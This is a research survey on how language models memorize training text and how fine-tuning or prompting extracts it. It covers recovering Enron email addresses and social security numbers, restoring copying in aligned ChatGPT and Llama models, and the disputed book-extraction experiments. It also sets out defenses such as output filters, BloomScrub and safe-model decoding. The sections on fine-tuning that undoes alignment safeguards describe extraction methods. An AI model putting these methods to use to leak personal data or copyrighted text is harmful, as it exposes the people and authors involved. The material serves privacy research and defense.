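A model can almost completely forget text that it learned briefly. In *Sleeping Secrets*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a GPT-2 model on 3,000 invented names, each paired with an email address that began with 12 random characters. The model then gave the right address for 95 of 100 test names, but for only one after further training on Wikipedia text that contained none of the addresses.

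Models recalled real addresses no better in *The Janus Interface* (Chen, Tang and colleagues, 2023), which trained three sizes of GPT-2 on the Enron emails and then on Wikipedia text. When asked for the addresses of 10,097 people from the emails, the models got at most 0.11% right.

Text that a large model saw many times in pretraining lasts much longer. The base model that Barmina and colleagues tested and most models in the differential privacy benchmark, both described earlier, kept most of the pretraining text they had memorized after further training. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization: A Close Look at Books*, fine-tuned the base version of Llama 3.1 70B for one epoch on up to 1,000 book excerpts, and it then reproduced other books about as well as before, or slightly worse.

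Forgetting isn't always permanent. In *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information in Language Model Training*, Borkar, Jagielski and colleagues (2025) tested their models after every tenth of a fine-tuning run. The models kept losing some email addresses and gaining others until the end of training. Some lost addresses returned when later training text shared fragments with them, such as a first name. The addresses a released model can output therefore depend partly on when the developer stopped training.

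### Fine-tuning ChatGPT

Alignment training can hide far more text than forgetting removes. Nasr and colleagues showed this by fine-tuning ChatGPT through OpenAI's public interface in late 2023 and early 2024, and they published the results in 2025. Their 2023 preprint had used only prompts.

They used two datasets of 1,000 texts each, one of ordinary documents from a public pretraining collection and the other of passages they had already extracted from ChatGPT. Both datasets trained the model to continue a text from its opening words instead of answering as a chatbot. Fine-tuning cost $3 for GPT-3.5 and $30 for GPT-4.

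The researchers then gave each model 1,000 short snippets of Wikipedia and compared its output with nine terabytes of public web text. They counted a token as memorized if it belonged to a 50-token passage that appeared in the web text but not in the fine-tuning data:

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After ordinary documents | After memorized passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.08% | 4.27% | 16.87% |
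| GPT-4 | 0.60% | 4.8% | 11.35% |
| Llama 2 Chat 70B | 0% | 0.12% | 1.44% |

The base version of Llama 2 70B scored 4.11%, so fine-tuning restored at most about a third of the base model's copying, and only 3% of it with ordinary documents. The same comparison can't be made for the GPT models because OpenAI has not released their base versions.

The fine-tuned models could also continue particular texts, reproducing the next 50 tokens for over 75% of the extracted passages held out of fine-tuning and about 4% of the book excerpts tested. A fine-tuned GPT-4 reproduced parts of several New York Times articles. OpenAI doesn't publish its training data, so the researchers could not confirm where each passage came from, but exact 50-token matches rarely happen by chance. Their counts are more likely too low than too high, since the web collection lacks some of the data OpenAI used.

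Production models can also output memorized text without fine-tuning. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) concluded from tests in August and September 2025 that safeguards had not removed this risk. GPT-4.1 resisted longer than other models and eventually refused to continue. A developer therefore can't assume that an aligned model reproduces no training text before fine-tuning.

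### Recovering books from Llama 3.1

Ma and colleagues repeated this kind of experiment on Llama 3.1 70B, whose base and aligned versions are both public. They fine-tuned the aligned version on 500 or 1,000 excerpts from 43 public-domain books, then tested it on nine other books. They gave the model 500 tokens of a book and had it produce the next 30. They scored each answer by Jaccard similarity, here the share of distinct tokens that the answer and the real text have in common, and took the median for each book.

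Before fine-tuning, the aligned model scored close to zero on all nine books. After training on 500 excerpts, it scored clearly higher on five of them. The median for *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* reached about 0.9, close to the base model's score. Scores for the other four hardly changed. Two of these were added to Project Gutenberg after the model's training cutoff, and the other two are so obscure that they may not have been in the training data. If fine-tuning had only made the model better at imitating old books, all nine scores should have risen.

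In a test of 32 books, scores rose with the number of Goodreads ratings (correlation 0.5), probably because popular books have more copies online. These scores don't measure how much of a book the model recites exactly, because a 30-token answer is shorter than the usual 50 and Jaccard similarity ignores word order.

The researchers compared each update from a rank-16 adapter with the original weight. About 14% of the weights changed by more than 1%, and only 0.15% changed by more than 100%. The large changes clustered in the earliest layers, where they were about seven times as common among attention weights as among MLP weights.

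This suggests that a small change is enough to undo the suppression, but it doesn't prove that the early layers cause it. A weight close to zero can change by more than its own size without affecting the output much. The researchers also had no adapter from an unrelated task for comparison, and fine-tuning on customer emails might change the early layers just as much. If those layers control the suppression, the firm could preserve it by keeping the adapter out of them, but nobody has tested this.

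### Recovering personal details with a few examples

The GPT-2 models in the Janus experiments had almost stopped giving correct addresses after their Wikipedia training. Chen and colleagues then fine-tuned them on 30 personal records from the earlier data and asked for the details of other people. They did the same with court judgments and with a collection of usernames and social security numbers. These are the results for the largest model, GPT-2 XL:

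| Detail requested | Records tested | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enron email address | 10,097 | 0.11% | 35.19% |
| The same, outside the enron.com domain | 3,283 | 0.19% | 3.71% |
| Place linked to a person in a judgment | 4,518 | 0.22% | 6.16% |
| Social security number | 1,618 | 0.06% | 2.08% |

Much of the 35% must come from guessing. Most Enron addresses combine a person's name with the company's domain, so a model that relearns the pattern can construct them. For addresses at other domains, the rate was about a tenth as high. In another experiment, all 50 fine-tuning addresses were from yahoo.com, and nearly 90% of the model's answers were then yahoo.com addresses.

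The model gave about 34 correct social security numbers. A random guess at a nine-digit number would be right about once in a billion tries, so at least some of the lost details were still in the weights.

Chen and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on 10 name-address pairs from the Enron emails, after which it gave 69.9% of the 1,000 addresses they asked for. Prompts that bypassed its refusals without fine-tuning had recovered none. Llama 2 7B gave no Enron addresses after fine-tuning on 100 pairs, perhaps because Meta had removed sites rich in personal information from its training data. The researchers relied on earlier reports that GPT-3.5 had trained on the Enron emails. They had no similar model that had never seen the emails, so it is unknown how many of the correct addresses GPT-3.5 guessed rather than recalled.

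### Separating recall from guessing

*Sleeping Secrets* compares a small model's recall before and after fine-tuning. Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 Medium on 3,000 name-address pairs from the Enron emails and then on Wikipedia text. The model still gave the right address for 42 of 100 target names. After they fine-tuned adapters on 50 pairs that the model had generated, it gave the right address for 63.

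The researchers then built a second GPT-2 Medium with the same training, except that it never saw the 100 target addresses. They attached the same adapters to it without retraining them. In one version, they had chosen the 50 training pairs by how probable the model found them, and in the other, at random:

| GPT-2 Medium | No adapter | Adapter, random pairs | Adapter, probable pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
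| Had seen the addresses | 42% | 53% | 63% |
| Had never seen them | 13% | 13% | 13% |

The 13% is the share of addresses a model can guess from the name and the usual format. If the adapters had taught the model to guess better, or had learned correct target addresses that happened to be in the generated pairs, the second model should have improved too. Only the model that had seen the addresses improved, so the gain depended on its earlier training. Testing the first model alone could not have shown this, because better guessing could also have raised its score from 42% to 63%.

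The control has a weakness. The researchers trained the adapters on the first model, so the adapters may fit the second model less well for reasons unrelated to the addresses. Training new adapters on the second model would be a stricter test. The experiment also used only one small model and 100 addresses, and the earlier training was a short run on 3,000 pairs, not pretraining.

Recovery still rose by 15 points for GPT-2 Medium and 14 points for GPT-2 Large when the adapters' training pairs contained no target addresses and used only names that appeared nowhere in the earlier data.

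The effect disappeared for details that don't follow a pattern. Recovery of the random 12-character addresses stayed at 1% after adaptation. Recovery of Enron contacts outside the company's domain barely changed, from 46% to 47%, although training on 50 real pairs raised it to 81%. After an unlearning method had lowered the probability of the target addresses, the adapters recovered almost nothing. The firm's account numbers are closest to the random addresses, so fine-tuning its email model on other text probably won't bring back numbers the model has forgotten, though the social security numbers in the Janus experiments show that a few can return.

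### Adding or removing other people's records

Borkar and colleagues tracked which email addresses models could output as ordinary fine-tuning continued, without trying to recover any. Late in training, addresses that the models had seen earlier but not yet output appeared about three times as often as addresses they had just seen.

To test whether this was only a delay, the researchers went back to the point where the model first saw an address and continued training with different text. They did this seven times for each of four addresses, and the address became extractable in about 36% of the runs. So most training text doesn't bring out a given address, but no particular text is required. As described earlier, shared names were the main trigger.

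The same link between records may explain the earlier finding that adding or removing some people's details exposed other people's. Borkar and colleagues conclude that ordinary fine-tuning could bring out personal data from pretraining. Their experiments support this only indirectly. The addresses came from the same fine-tuning run, so the model had seen them much more recently than most pretraining text.

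### Three explanations

Removing a model's tendency to refuse may be necessary for some recovery from aligned models, but it isn't enough to explain these results. It could explain those for Llama 3.1, where fine-tuning improved recovery from the aligned version and not from the base version, which had no refusals to lose. With GPT-3.5, however, prompts that bypassed refusals every time recovered no Enron addresses, while fine-tuning on 10 pairs recovered most of them. Fine-tuning also increased recovery from GPT-2, which had no alignment training.

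Nasr and colleagues propose that fine-tuning returns the model to its pretraining task of continuing whatever text it receives. An aligned model treats the start of a news article as a message to answer, so it may never reach the point where the article's next sentence becomes probable. This fits their results and those from Llama 3.1, since both teams trained the models to continue text. It also fits the results for GPT-3.5 Instruct, a similar OpenAI model that follows instructions but isn't a chatbot. Without fine-tuning, 2.48% of GPT-3.5 Instruct's output was memorized text, compared with 0.08% for GPT-3.5. The explanation doesn't work for GPT-2, which always continues text, and it doesn't explain why training GPT-3.5 on memorized passages restored four times as much copying as training it on ordinary documents, when both taught the same task.

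The remaining explanation is that similar records change the weights in similar ways. If the model trains on a new record z with step size η, the loss on an older record t changes by approximately

change in loss on t ≈ −η × ∇L(t) · ∇L(z)

where ∇L is the gradient. If the two gradients point in similar directions, their product is positive, and training on z also makes t more probable. A person's name and address in the new data could therefore strengthen another person's name and address from the old data. For large steps, a further term can cancel the gain, so the formula holds only for small ones.

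Li and colleagues measured how closely the gradients of different training sets matched the gradient of the target addresses, on a scale from −1 to 1. Randomly chosen pairs had a match of 0.03, and recovery in the main experiment was 53%. Pairs chosen by an earlier version of their method had a match of 0.63 and recovery of 63%, and real private pairs had a match of 0.81 and recovery of 66%. Recovery was higher where the match was higher, but the random pairs gained 11 points with a match close to zero, so the gradients at the start of training can't account for the whole effect.

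Shared gradients explain why random addresses didn't return, because learning one address doesn't help the model reproduce another. They explain the Llama 3.1 results less well, because training on book excerpts should have helped the base version reproduce other books but didn't. Perhaps that version was already reproducing nearly everything it could.

Fine-tuning seems to bring back pretraining text mostly by undoing chat behaviour in aligned models, and through similarity between old and new records in models without alignment training. The 2026 experiments with novels used a writing task instead of plain continuation, so if their disputed results hold up, losing the chat format can't be the whole explanation for aligned models.

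The firm should train on customer messages and replies in the model's chat format, because training on raw emails as plain text would be closer to what Nasr and colleagues did. It should also mask names and addresses in signatures, because they resemble the pairs in the Janus experiments. Nobody has tested either precaution on customer emails.

### A check for the email model

Li and colleagues compared two models with different training histories on the same records. The firm can't do this, since it has no copy of its 8-billion-weight model that missed a particular book in pretraining. It can instead compare texts that the model memorized with similar texts that it never saw. Suppose the firm started with an aligned model whose developer also publishes the base version:

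1. Collect passages from popular public-domain books, standard software licences and other public texts, with only a few from each text. Run the 50-token prefix test on the base version, and keep the passages that it reproduces.
2. Collect the same number of passages from similar texts published after the model's training cutoff, and remove any that quote older works.
3. Run both sets through the aligned starting model and the fine-tuned model, once in the chat format and once as plain text.
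4. Count how many passages the fine-tuned model gained and how many it lost.

These invented results are for 200 passages of each kind, tested as plain text:

| Model | Memorized passages reproduced | Unseen passages reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 200 | 0 |
| Aligned starting model | 10 | 0 |
| Fine-tuned model | 48 | 0 |

The base version scores 200 because the firm selected the passages that way. Its score shows how much copying the alignment training could be hiding. The firm can then calculate how much of this copying fine-tuning restored:

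restored share = (fine-tuned − aligned) ÷ (base − aligned) = (48 − 10) ÷ (200 − 10) = 20%

If the fine-tuned model also reproduced some unseen passages, the firm would have to find out why before trusting the result.

A small rise can be due to chance. If the fine-tuned model gained six passages and lost three, random changes would produce a split at least that uneven about half the time. If it gained 41 and lost three, chance would be very unlikely to explain the difference. The firm should also repeat the test on a model trained with another seed.

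The greedy test can also miss a partial return, so the firm should compare the probabilities of all 200 passages before and after fine-tuning.

The prefix test shows what a determined user could get. To see what customers are likely to receive, the firm can generate replies to held-out customer messages and search those replies for 50-token matches with the public texts. As with the prefix test on the emails, finding no matches is weaker evidence if the firm publishes the adapter.

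Personal details need a separate test, because a model can recover an address without reproducing any passage. The firm can ask both models for the published contact addresses of public bodies, and use invented bodies with similar names as the control. If the fine-tuned model answers more often for real and invented bodies alike, it has only become more likely to guess. If it gives more correct addresses for the real bodies, including some that can't be guessed from the name, fine-tuning has probably made stored details easier to extract.

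If the firm started with the base version, the same test mostly measures forgetting, and the model should still reproduce nearly all 200 passages after two epochs on the emails.

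## Judge the 2026 experiments on copyrighted books

The firm's check looks for exact 50-token matches with public texts. Liu and colleagues used a much looser measure on copyrighted books and reported far more copying. They fine-tuned three leading models to write prose and concluded that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of some books, including books by authors whose work was not in the fine-tuning data. Cooper, who has co-written other studies measuring book memorization, considers the method behind that figure invalid but accepts the verbatim passages of several hundred words from the same experiments as genuine extraction.

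### Expanding summaries into books

Liu and colleagues tested 81 books by 47 contemporary authors, all published before the models' knowledge cutoffs. They cut each book into excerpts of 300 to 500 words. GPT-4o then summarized each excerpt in about half its length, naming the characters and keeping the events in order.

The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.1 to turn a summary back into the original excerpt. Commercial writing assistants do similar work, so a developer could train a model this way without meaning to copy anything. They then gave the models summaries from books held out of fine-tuning and sampled 100 answers to each summary. Unlike a prefix test, this method gives the model no opening passage to continue.

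For 30 of the books, the models had trained on 329 to 5,736 excerpts from the same author's other work. For the other 51, by 32 authors, they had trained only on books by the Japanese novelist Haruki Murakami. The three models wrote more than 7 million answers for the roughly 24,400 excerpts in the 81 books.

### The coverage score

A program compares every answer with the whole book and marks each run of five or more matching words. If a run contains a stretch of at least five words that also appears in the summary, the program removes that stretch and keeps the rest only if five words remain. The score is

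coverage = words of the book inside at least one remaining match ÷ all words in the book

Suppose a whole book consists of these 20 words: "The old ferry left the harbour at dawn, and nobody on the quay waved to the women at the rail." The summary is "At dawn an old ferry leaves, and no one waves to the women at the rail." Three of the model's answers match part of the book:

| Answer | Matching run | Words counted |
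|---|---|---|
| The ferry left the harbour at dawn in heavy rain. | ferry left the harbour at dawn | 6 |
| It was early, and nobody on the quay waved to them. | and nobody on the quay waved to | 7 |
| Somebody waved to the women at the rail. | waved to the women at the rail | 0 |

The third run doesn't count because its last six words are in the summary, which leaves only "waved". The other two runs cover 13 of the 20 words, so coverage is 65%, although no answer contains more than seven words in a row from the book that weren't in the summary.

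The two counted runs are also next to each other in the book, so the paper's "longest memorized block" would be 13 words long, even though no answer contains a passage of that length. In the real results, the longest block can be much longer than any passage a user could receive. For *The Hunger Games*, GPT-4o's longest block was 3,761 words, but the longest passage in any single answer was 467 words.

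### Results for different fine-tuning data

Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o had an average coverage of 7.4%, and no answer reproduced more than 26 consecutive words. The researchers ran this baseline only on GPT-4o, to save money, so the increases they report for Gemini and DeepSeek are relative to GPT-4o's baseline, not each model's own.

After fine-tuning, average coverage was 35% for books by the author in the training data and 49% for books by other authors. The two groups contain different books, so the higher figure doesn't mean that Murakami's novels work better as training data. The second group includes bestsellers such as *Twilight*, and coverage was higher for books with more Goodreads ratings (correlation 0.70). When the researchers replaced Murakami with five randomly chosen authors, coverage of the same test books changed by only about 3%.

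GPT-4o reproduced 59 separate passages of more than 20 words from Junot Díaz's *The Brief Wondrous Life of Oscar Wao* after training on a small dataset of 329 excerpts from his other work. The longest passage was 73 words.

The kind of text mattered more. To test this, the researchers used one novel, Margaret Atwood's *The Handmaid's Tale*, and trained the models either on Murakami or on the same number of computer-generated stories:

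| Model | Coverage after Murakami | Longest passage | Coverage after synthetic stories | Longest passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% | 425 words | 19% | 18 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71% | 326 words | 28% | 64 words |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 51% | 244 words | 20% | 90 words |

Training on Virginia Woolf's public-domain novels gave about the same results as training on Murakami. Liu and colleagues infer that training on text the model already knows from pretraining reactivates other memorized text, while training on new text does not. Similarly, in the earlier ChatGPT experiments, training on memorized passages restored more copying than training on ordinary documents. But Woolf's novels differ from synthetic stories in both style and familiarity. Fine-tuning on recent human fiction that the models had never seen would separate the two explanations, but the researchers didn't try that.

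The paper's abstract, as listed by the machine-learning conference ICML, describes the result of training on synthetic stories as "near-zero extraction". Cooper objects that 19% can't be near zero in a control if it counts as a fifth of a book in the main experiment. For long passages, the description fits GPT-4o, whose longest was 18 words both before and after this training, but not the other two models. A later version of the abstract makes a weaker claim.

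### Why five words is too short

The usual minimum match is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. In the Wikipedia test described earlier, even 10-token matches included many false positives, and five words is shorter still. Pooling answers makes coincidental matches more likely, because with 100 answers per excerpt, the models write about 10 million words for a 100,000-word book, and a common phrase needs to match only once. If that phrase occurs six times in the book, the program counts all six places.

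Cooper found that 24 of 243 combinations of book and model had coverage of 20% to 51% but no passage of more than 20 words. After fine-tuning, GPT-4o had 47% coverage of John Grisham's *The Client*, yet its longest passage was 20 words. GPT-4o had only 22% coverage of Annie Proulx's *Close Range*, but produced 42 passages of more than 20 words. Coverage is therefore a poor measure of how much recognizable text a model reproduces.

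Cooper couldn't tell how much of the coverage came from short matches because the paper didn't report their lengths. The later version does, assigning each covered word to the longest match that contains it:

| Length of match | Share of covered words, same author | Share of covered words, other authors |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 words | 89.8% | 76.6% |
| 10–19 words | 6.7% | 11.7% |
| 20–49 words | 1.8% | 6.1% |
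| 50 words or more | 1.7% | 5.6% |

These figures support Cooper's objection to the averages. For books by other authors, average coverage was 49%, and matches of 50 words or more made up 5.6% of that, or about 2.7% of a book. Including matches of 20 to 49 words raises the total to about 5.7% of a book. If only matches of at least 37 words counted, the models would have reproduced roughly 3% to 6% of an average book, rather than half of it. For books by the same author, the range would be about 0.6% to 1.2%.

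A few popular books are very different from the average. These five results had the largest share of coverage from long passages:

| Book | Model | Coverage | Share of the book in passages of 50 words or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Coraline* | GPT-4o | 91.9% | 68.9% |
| *The Hunger Games* | GPT-4o | 79.2% | 43.6% |
| *Twilight* | GPT-4o | 85.9% | 43.6% |
| *Sapiens* | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 85.1% | 41.6% |
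| *Sapiens* | GPT-4o | 68.1% | 24.1% |

GPT-4o produced more than two thirds of *Coraline* in passages longer than the usual minimum, so the objection to five-word matches doesn't apply. This result is strong evidence that the model memorized much of the book.

### Words that the summary supplies

Cooper's other main objection is to the prompts, whose detailed summaries give the model the characters, the events and some of the author's words. In the ferry example, the summary supplied "ferry" and "dawn", and a writer who had never seen the book might well add "left the harbour at". The program removes only unbroken runs of five words that also appear in the summary, so it counted all six words as memorized. The released code also includes an instruction for GPT-4o to use every sentence of the summary in order. Cooper found no such instruction for the other two models.

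In the later version of the paper, Liu and colleagues tested for this problem using four measures of how much each summary overlapped with its excerpt. On average, a summary contained 57% of the excerpt's names and 20% of its other main words. Across 73,170 combinations of excerpt and model, none of the four measures predicted the length of the longest match, and all correlations were between −0.04 and 0.08.

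This test doesn't settle the objection, because it uses only the longest match for each excerpt, while coverage comes mostly from many short matches. A correlation also depends on differences between summaries. If all the summaries leaked a similar amount, the correlation would be close to zero even if leakage produced many of the matches.

Leakage is a much less likely explanation for the long passages. Cooper agrees that a model could hardly reassemble 200 consecutive words from a summary. The models also often recited a part of the book that the summary didn't describe, so the wording couldn't have come from the summary. This was true of 40% of GPT-4o's passages of more than 20 words, 21% of Gemini's and 14% of DeepSeek's. In Salman Rushdie's *Midnight's Children*, summaries of 23 different excerpts led to the same passage.

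Liu and colleagues also stress that the three models agreed on which books were easiest to reproduce (correlation at least 0.90) and largely on which words. They attribute this to shared training data. But all three models received the same summaries of the same books, so leakage and stock phrases would also tend to produce the same short matches. Agreement measured only on long passages would be better evidence of shared training data.

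### The control that is missing

Cooper says the researchers should have run the whole procedure on books published after the models' training. Coverage on those books would show how much of the score comes from predictable wording and leakage.

In the later version, Liu and colleagues used a different control, scoring each of 30 books against answers the fine-tuned models wrote for three unrelated books. Average coverage was 11.1%, compared with 0.9% when they scored one published book against another. Coverage is probably higher for the answers because they contain about 100 times as much text as a book.

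This floor makes chance an unlikely explanation for averages of 35% and 49%. It doesn't measure leakage, because the models wrote those answers from summaries of other books, with different characters and events. A new novel tested with its own summaries would probably score higher than 11%.

The synthetic-story experiment gives a rough idea of how much higher, because it did use the tested novel's own summaries. Its coverage was 19% to 28%. Some of that was real copying, such as DeepSeek's 90-word passage, so false matches alone might have scored lower. But Cooper suggests that training on real novels may make a model better at turning a detailed summary into a novelist's wording, which would raise the score without any memorization.

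Coverage between 20% and 30% is therefore weak evidence of memorization. Scores of 70% or more are far above either control, but nobody has measured what a comparable new book would score.

### The comparison with Llama 3.1 405B

The later version of the paper also compares the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.1 405B on the same books. The base model reproduced much of their text, while the aligned model's coverage was low, near the baseline. Fine-tuning the aligned model on Murakami restored most of the copying. Fine-tuning therefore increased copying compared with the aligned model but not the base model, as in the smaller Llama experiment described earlier.

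This comparison depends on the disputed score, so the order of the three versions is more reliable than the gaps between them, and the aligned model's low coverage may reflect no copying at all. The fine-tuned model's high scores on two French novels are harder to explain by leakage. The model had trained only on English text, and if the summaries were also in English, they could have supplied the names but very little of the French wording.

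### Whole books without fine-tuning

Other researchers have recovered much longer passages without any fine-tuning. *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* reports tests of 13 open-weight models on Books3, a collection of pirated books. The models differed greatly in how much they had memorized, and some reproduced substantial parts of some books. From Llama 3.1 70B, the researchers extracted nearly all of the first Harry Potter novel, more than 300 pages, in one continuous run from a short prompt. *Extracting books from production language models* reports similar tests on commercial systems.

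The fine-tuned models produced nothing comparable. Their longest single passage was 467 words, and the fragments were mixed with other text and in no particular order. Anyone assembling a book from them would need a copy of the book to write the summaries and sort the answers.

It would also be expensive. Liu and colleagues didn't report what they spent, which Cooper calls a serious omission in a paper about the security of commercial systems. Cooper estimates that generating the answers from GPT-4o alone would cost at least $11,500, or about $140 per book, at OpenAI's discounted rate for bulk requests. Fine-tuning would add about $300.

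The cost is a good reason to doubt that people will use this method to avoid buying novels. It matters less to a developer whose users might receive a copied passage by accident, since fine-tuning is cheap and one answer costs almost nothing. That developer needs to know how often a single answer contains a long passage, which the paper doesn't report. A passage that appears in 1% of answers has a 63% chance of appearing at least once in 100 attempts, so it would probably count as reproduced, even though 99% of users who asked once would not see it.

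### Why courts and litigants care

US copyright law allows some copying without permission as fair use, and one of the four factors judges weigh is harm to the market for the original. In 2025, the judges in *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, two cases about training on books, accepted fair-use defences of the training itself. Liu and colleagues, who include the law professor Jane Ginsburg, note that neither court had evidence of models reproducing the books.

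In *Kadrey*, Judge Chhabria thought the authors might have won by showing that Meta's models would flood the market with similar works, but they had presented no evidence of it. Authors Alliance's *On Memorization* (2026), from a non-profit organisation for authors, describes the new memorization research as part of an effort to supply evidence of market harm. Verbatim copies could cause a different kind of harm from a flood of similar books, because a reader might use the copy instead of buying the original.

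Safeguards matter for the same reason. In the Google Books case, the court accepted Google's scans partly because it found the company's security impressive. Liu and colleagues argue that a developer has a weaker defence if customers can undo a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it. The US Copyright Office similarly wrote in a 2025 report that effective limits on output can help a developer's case.

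Whether the weights contain copies could also decide where authors can sue. In *Getty Images v. Stability AI* (2025), the English High Court found no infringement in the UK because the image model did not store its training data. Liu and colleagues argue that if a court accepted that a model's weights hold copies, authors could sue in every country where the model is available, even if the developer trained it elsewhere.

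The long passages are relevant to that argument and don't depend on the coverage score. Cooper agrees that a model can be a copy of the data it has memorized, but doesn't know how much weight courts will give to this. The evidence that fine-tuned models could replace the books is much weaker, because of the cost and the scattered fragments. Cooper published the critique after people considering lawsuits asked about citing the paper.

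The experiments also provide some evidence about where the developers got the books. Liu and colleagues searched two web collections, with over 8 trillion tokens in total, for the 50 longest passages from each book. On average, 61% had no exact match, which suggested that the models had trained on complete books. When the researchers ignored punctuation and capitalization, 26% had no match. Some of these passages were also on the web, but page formatting in the middle prevented a match. Of the 81 books, 80 are in Books3 or Library Genesis, another pirated collection, so training on whole copies is plausible, though the web search adds only modest support for it.

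### Applying the lessons to the emails

The firm's 2,000 emails fall within the range of dataset sizes that led models to reproduce book passages, so a small dataset alone does not prevent this. The content of the emails is more reassuring because private emails, like the synthetic stories, are unlikely to be in the pretraining text. But two of the three models produced long passages even after training on synthetic stories, so the firm still needs to run its own check on an aligned starting model.

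A firm that trains a writing assistant on published novels should expect more copying, and should add contemporary novels to that check.

The coverage score would be especially misleading for emails. Suppose the firm drew 100 replies to each customer message and pooled every five-word match with its training emails. Greetings and standard explanations might produce a coverage of 60%. If the same procedure gave 55% for the reference emails, only five points could be due to training on the training emails, and even that difference could be chance. The firm would need to prompt the model with each set's own customer messages, because a message can supply words that also appear in the true reply.

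## Limit copying after training

If the finished model copies some of its training emails, the firm can clean them and retrain, as described earlier. Retraining won't help with text that the model memorized in pretraining or with copying that the tests missed, so the firm can also filter the model's answers, change how the program chooses tokens, or train the weights further. A filter is the easiest to try because it works with any model.

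### Output filters

Some filters compare each finished answer with stored text and block or change anything that matches. The filter on GitHub's coding assistant Copilot reportedly blocks exact matches longer than 150 characters (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025, *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*). Other filters work while the model is writing. *SCOPE* (2025) describes blocklist decoding, in which the program discards any token that would complete a stored word sequence and takes the next most probable one.

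A filter must store something about every text it protects, but it can record hashes of all the text's short strings in a Bloom filter, a compact table of bits, instead of keeping the text itself. The table never misses a stored string, but it sometimes reports a match for a string that isn't there. The firm's 400,000 tokens contain about 1.6 million overlapping strings of 25 characters. At a false-match rate of one in a thousand, the table needs about 14.4 bits per string, or 3 megabytes. The firm should keep the table private, because anyone with a copy could test guesses such as "my account number is" followed by each possible number.

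Protecting pretraining text is harder because the firm doesn't have a copy of it. The firm can add popular books and software licences to the table, but the filter will miss any text the firm leaves out.

Exact matching also misses copies with small changes. *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (2022) reports that Copilot's filter let through memorized code with different capitalization, spacing or small errors, even when the prompts didn't ask for changes. It also let through memorized code when prompts asked for another style. According to *SCOPE*, paraphrases and minor edits can get past blocklist decoding.

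Zhang and colleagues built a filter called BloomScrub that ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation. It looks up every 25-character string in an answer and joins overlapping matches. If a match exceeds a set length, a second model rewrites the passage, and the program checks it again. After several failed rewrites, the system can decline to answer. To test it, the researchers gave a model the first 200 tokens of news articles and measured the longest overlap between any answer and the article's real continuation:

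| Safeguard | First news collection | Second news collection |
|---|---|---|
| None | 542 characters | 314 characters |
| Instruction not to copy | 542 | 575 |
| Blocklist decoding | 73 | 164 |
| BloomScrub | 54 | 50 |

BloomScrub lowered answer relevance by only 0.1 to 0.2 points on a five-point scale. If the system refuses to answer whenever rewriting fails, it cannot output a stored passage longer than the set length, though it can still output a paraphrase of one.

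The firm would have to exempt its standard notice from such a filter. Account numbers again need a separate check. The program can look for six-digit numbers in each reply and allow only those that belong to the customer receiving the reply. This check needs no stored emails and works however the model words the sentence.

### Decoding with a safe model

Developers can also combine the fine-tuned model with a safe model that was never trained on the private text. When the fine-tuned model reproduces a memorized passage, the safe model gives the same words a very low probability, and the combined system can use this difference to limit copying.

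Vyas, Kakade and Barak (2023), in *On Provable Copyright Protection for Generative Models*, define a guarantee for this. The combined system is k-near access-free if, for every prompt x and output y,

Pr(y | x) ≤ 2^k × Pr_safe(y | x)

If the safe model gives a passage a probability of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, the combined system at k = 10 outputs it with a probability of at most 2¹⁰ × 2⁻¹⁰⁰ = 2⁻⁹⁰, or about 10⁻²⁷. The same k protects short secrets much less. If the safe model gives every six-digit account number equal probability, the correct one has a probability of one in a million, so the limit at k = 10 is about 0.1%. At k = 20 the limit is above 100% and has no effect.

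The guarantee covers one answer to one prompt. According to *Blameless Users in a Clean Room* (2025), it doesn't extend to many prompts, so a user might still collect a passage in pieces. The guarantee also assumes the program samples from the combined probabilities. Greedy decoding can break it by turning a slightly higher probability for the memorized token into a certainty.

Vyas and colleagues obtain safe models by splitting the training data into two parts, with each protected text in only one of them, and training a model on each part. For each token, the method takes the lower of the two models' probabilities and rescales these values to add up to 1. Suppose one model has memorized a customer's six-digit number and gives the correct next digit a probability of 91% and each of the other nine digits 1%, while the other model gives every digit 10%. The lower values are 10% for the correct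 digit and 1% for each of the others, which rescale to 53% and 5%. The chance of sampling all six digits correctly falls from 57% to 2%, which is still far too high.

### Splitting the fine-tuning set between two models

In the February 2026 paper *Provably Protecting Fine-Tuned LLMs from Training Data Extraction while Preserving Utility*, Segal, Elovici and Shabtai improve this method in two ways. First, they divide each probability by the geometric mean of the probabilities in its distribution. In the example, the first model's values become 58 for the correct digit and 0.64 for each of the others, and the second model's values are all 1. Taking the lower of the two values for each digit and rescaling gives 15% for the correct digit and 9.5% for each of the others, so the chance of sampling the whole number is about one in 93,000.

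Fine-tuning also shifts the probabilities of many unrelated tokens, which weakens the protection. So at each step, the method keeps only the ten most important changes in each model and resets every other token to its relative value in the starting model.

The researchers fine-tuned pairs of 7-billion-weight models, with 3,000 examples for each model. They trained for 50 epochs to encourage memorization, except in the canary test, which ran for 5 epochs with three-word canaries that each appeared three times. In the personal-data test, they gave the system an invented name and tried to recover the 10-digit ID paired with it in training:

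| Method | Mean canary exposure | Whole IDs recovered | Average digits recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model, no protection | 28 bits | 73% | 7.4 |
| Lower of two raw probabilities | 8.8 | 15% | 2.4 |
| Lower of two relative probabilities | 3.6 | 6% | 1.9 |
| Relative probabilities, with resetting | 1.4 | under 0.1% | 0.4 |
| Unseen canaries and IDs, no protection | 1.4 | about 0% | 0.1 |

The full method reduced exposure to the level of canaries the model had never seen, but a weaker sign of memorization remained in ordinary text. Given the true preceding words, the protected system correctly predicted the next token of its training abstracts 46% of the time. The unprotected model did so 84% of the time on the training abstracts and 38% of the time on unseen abstracts.

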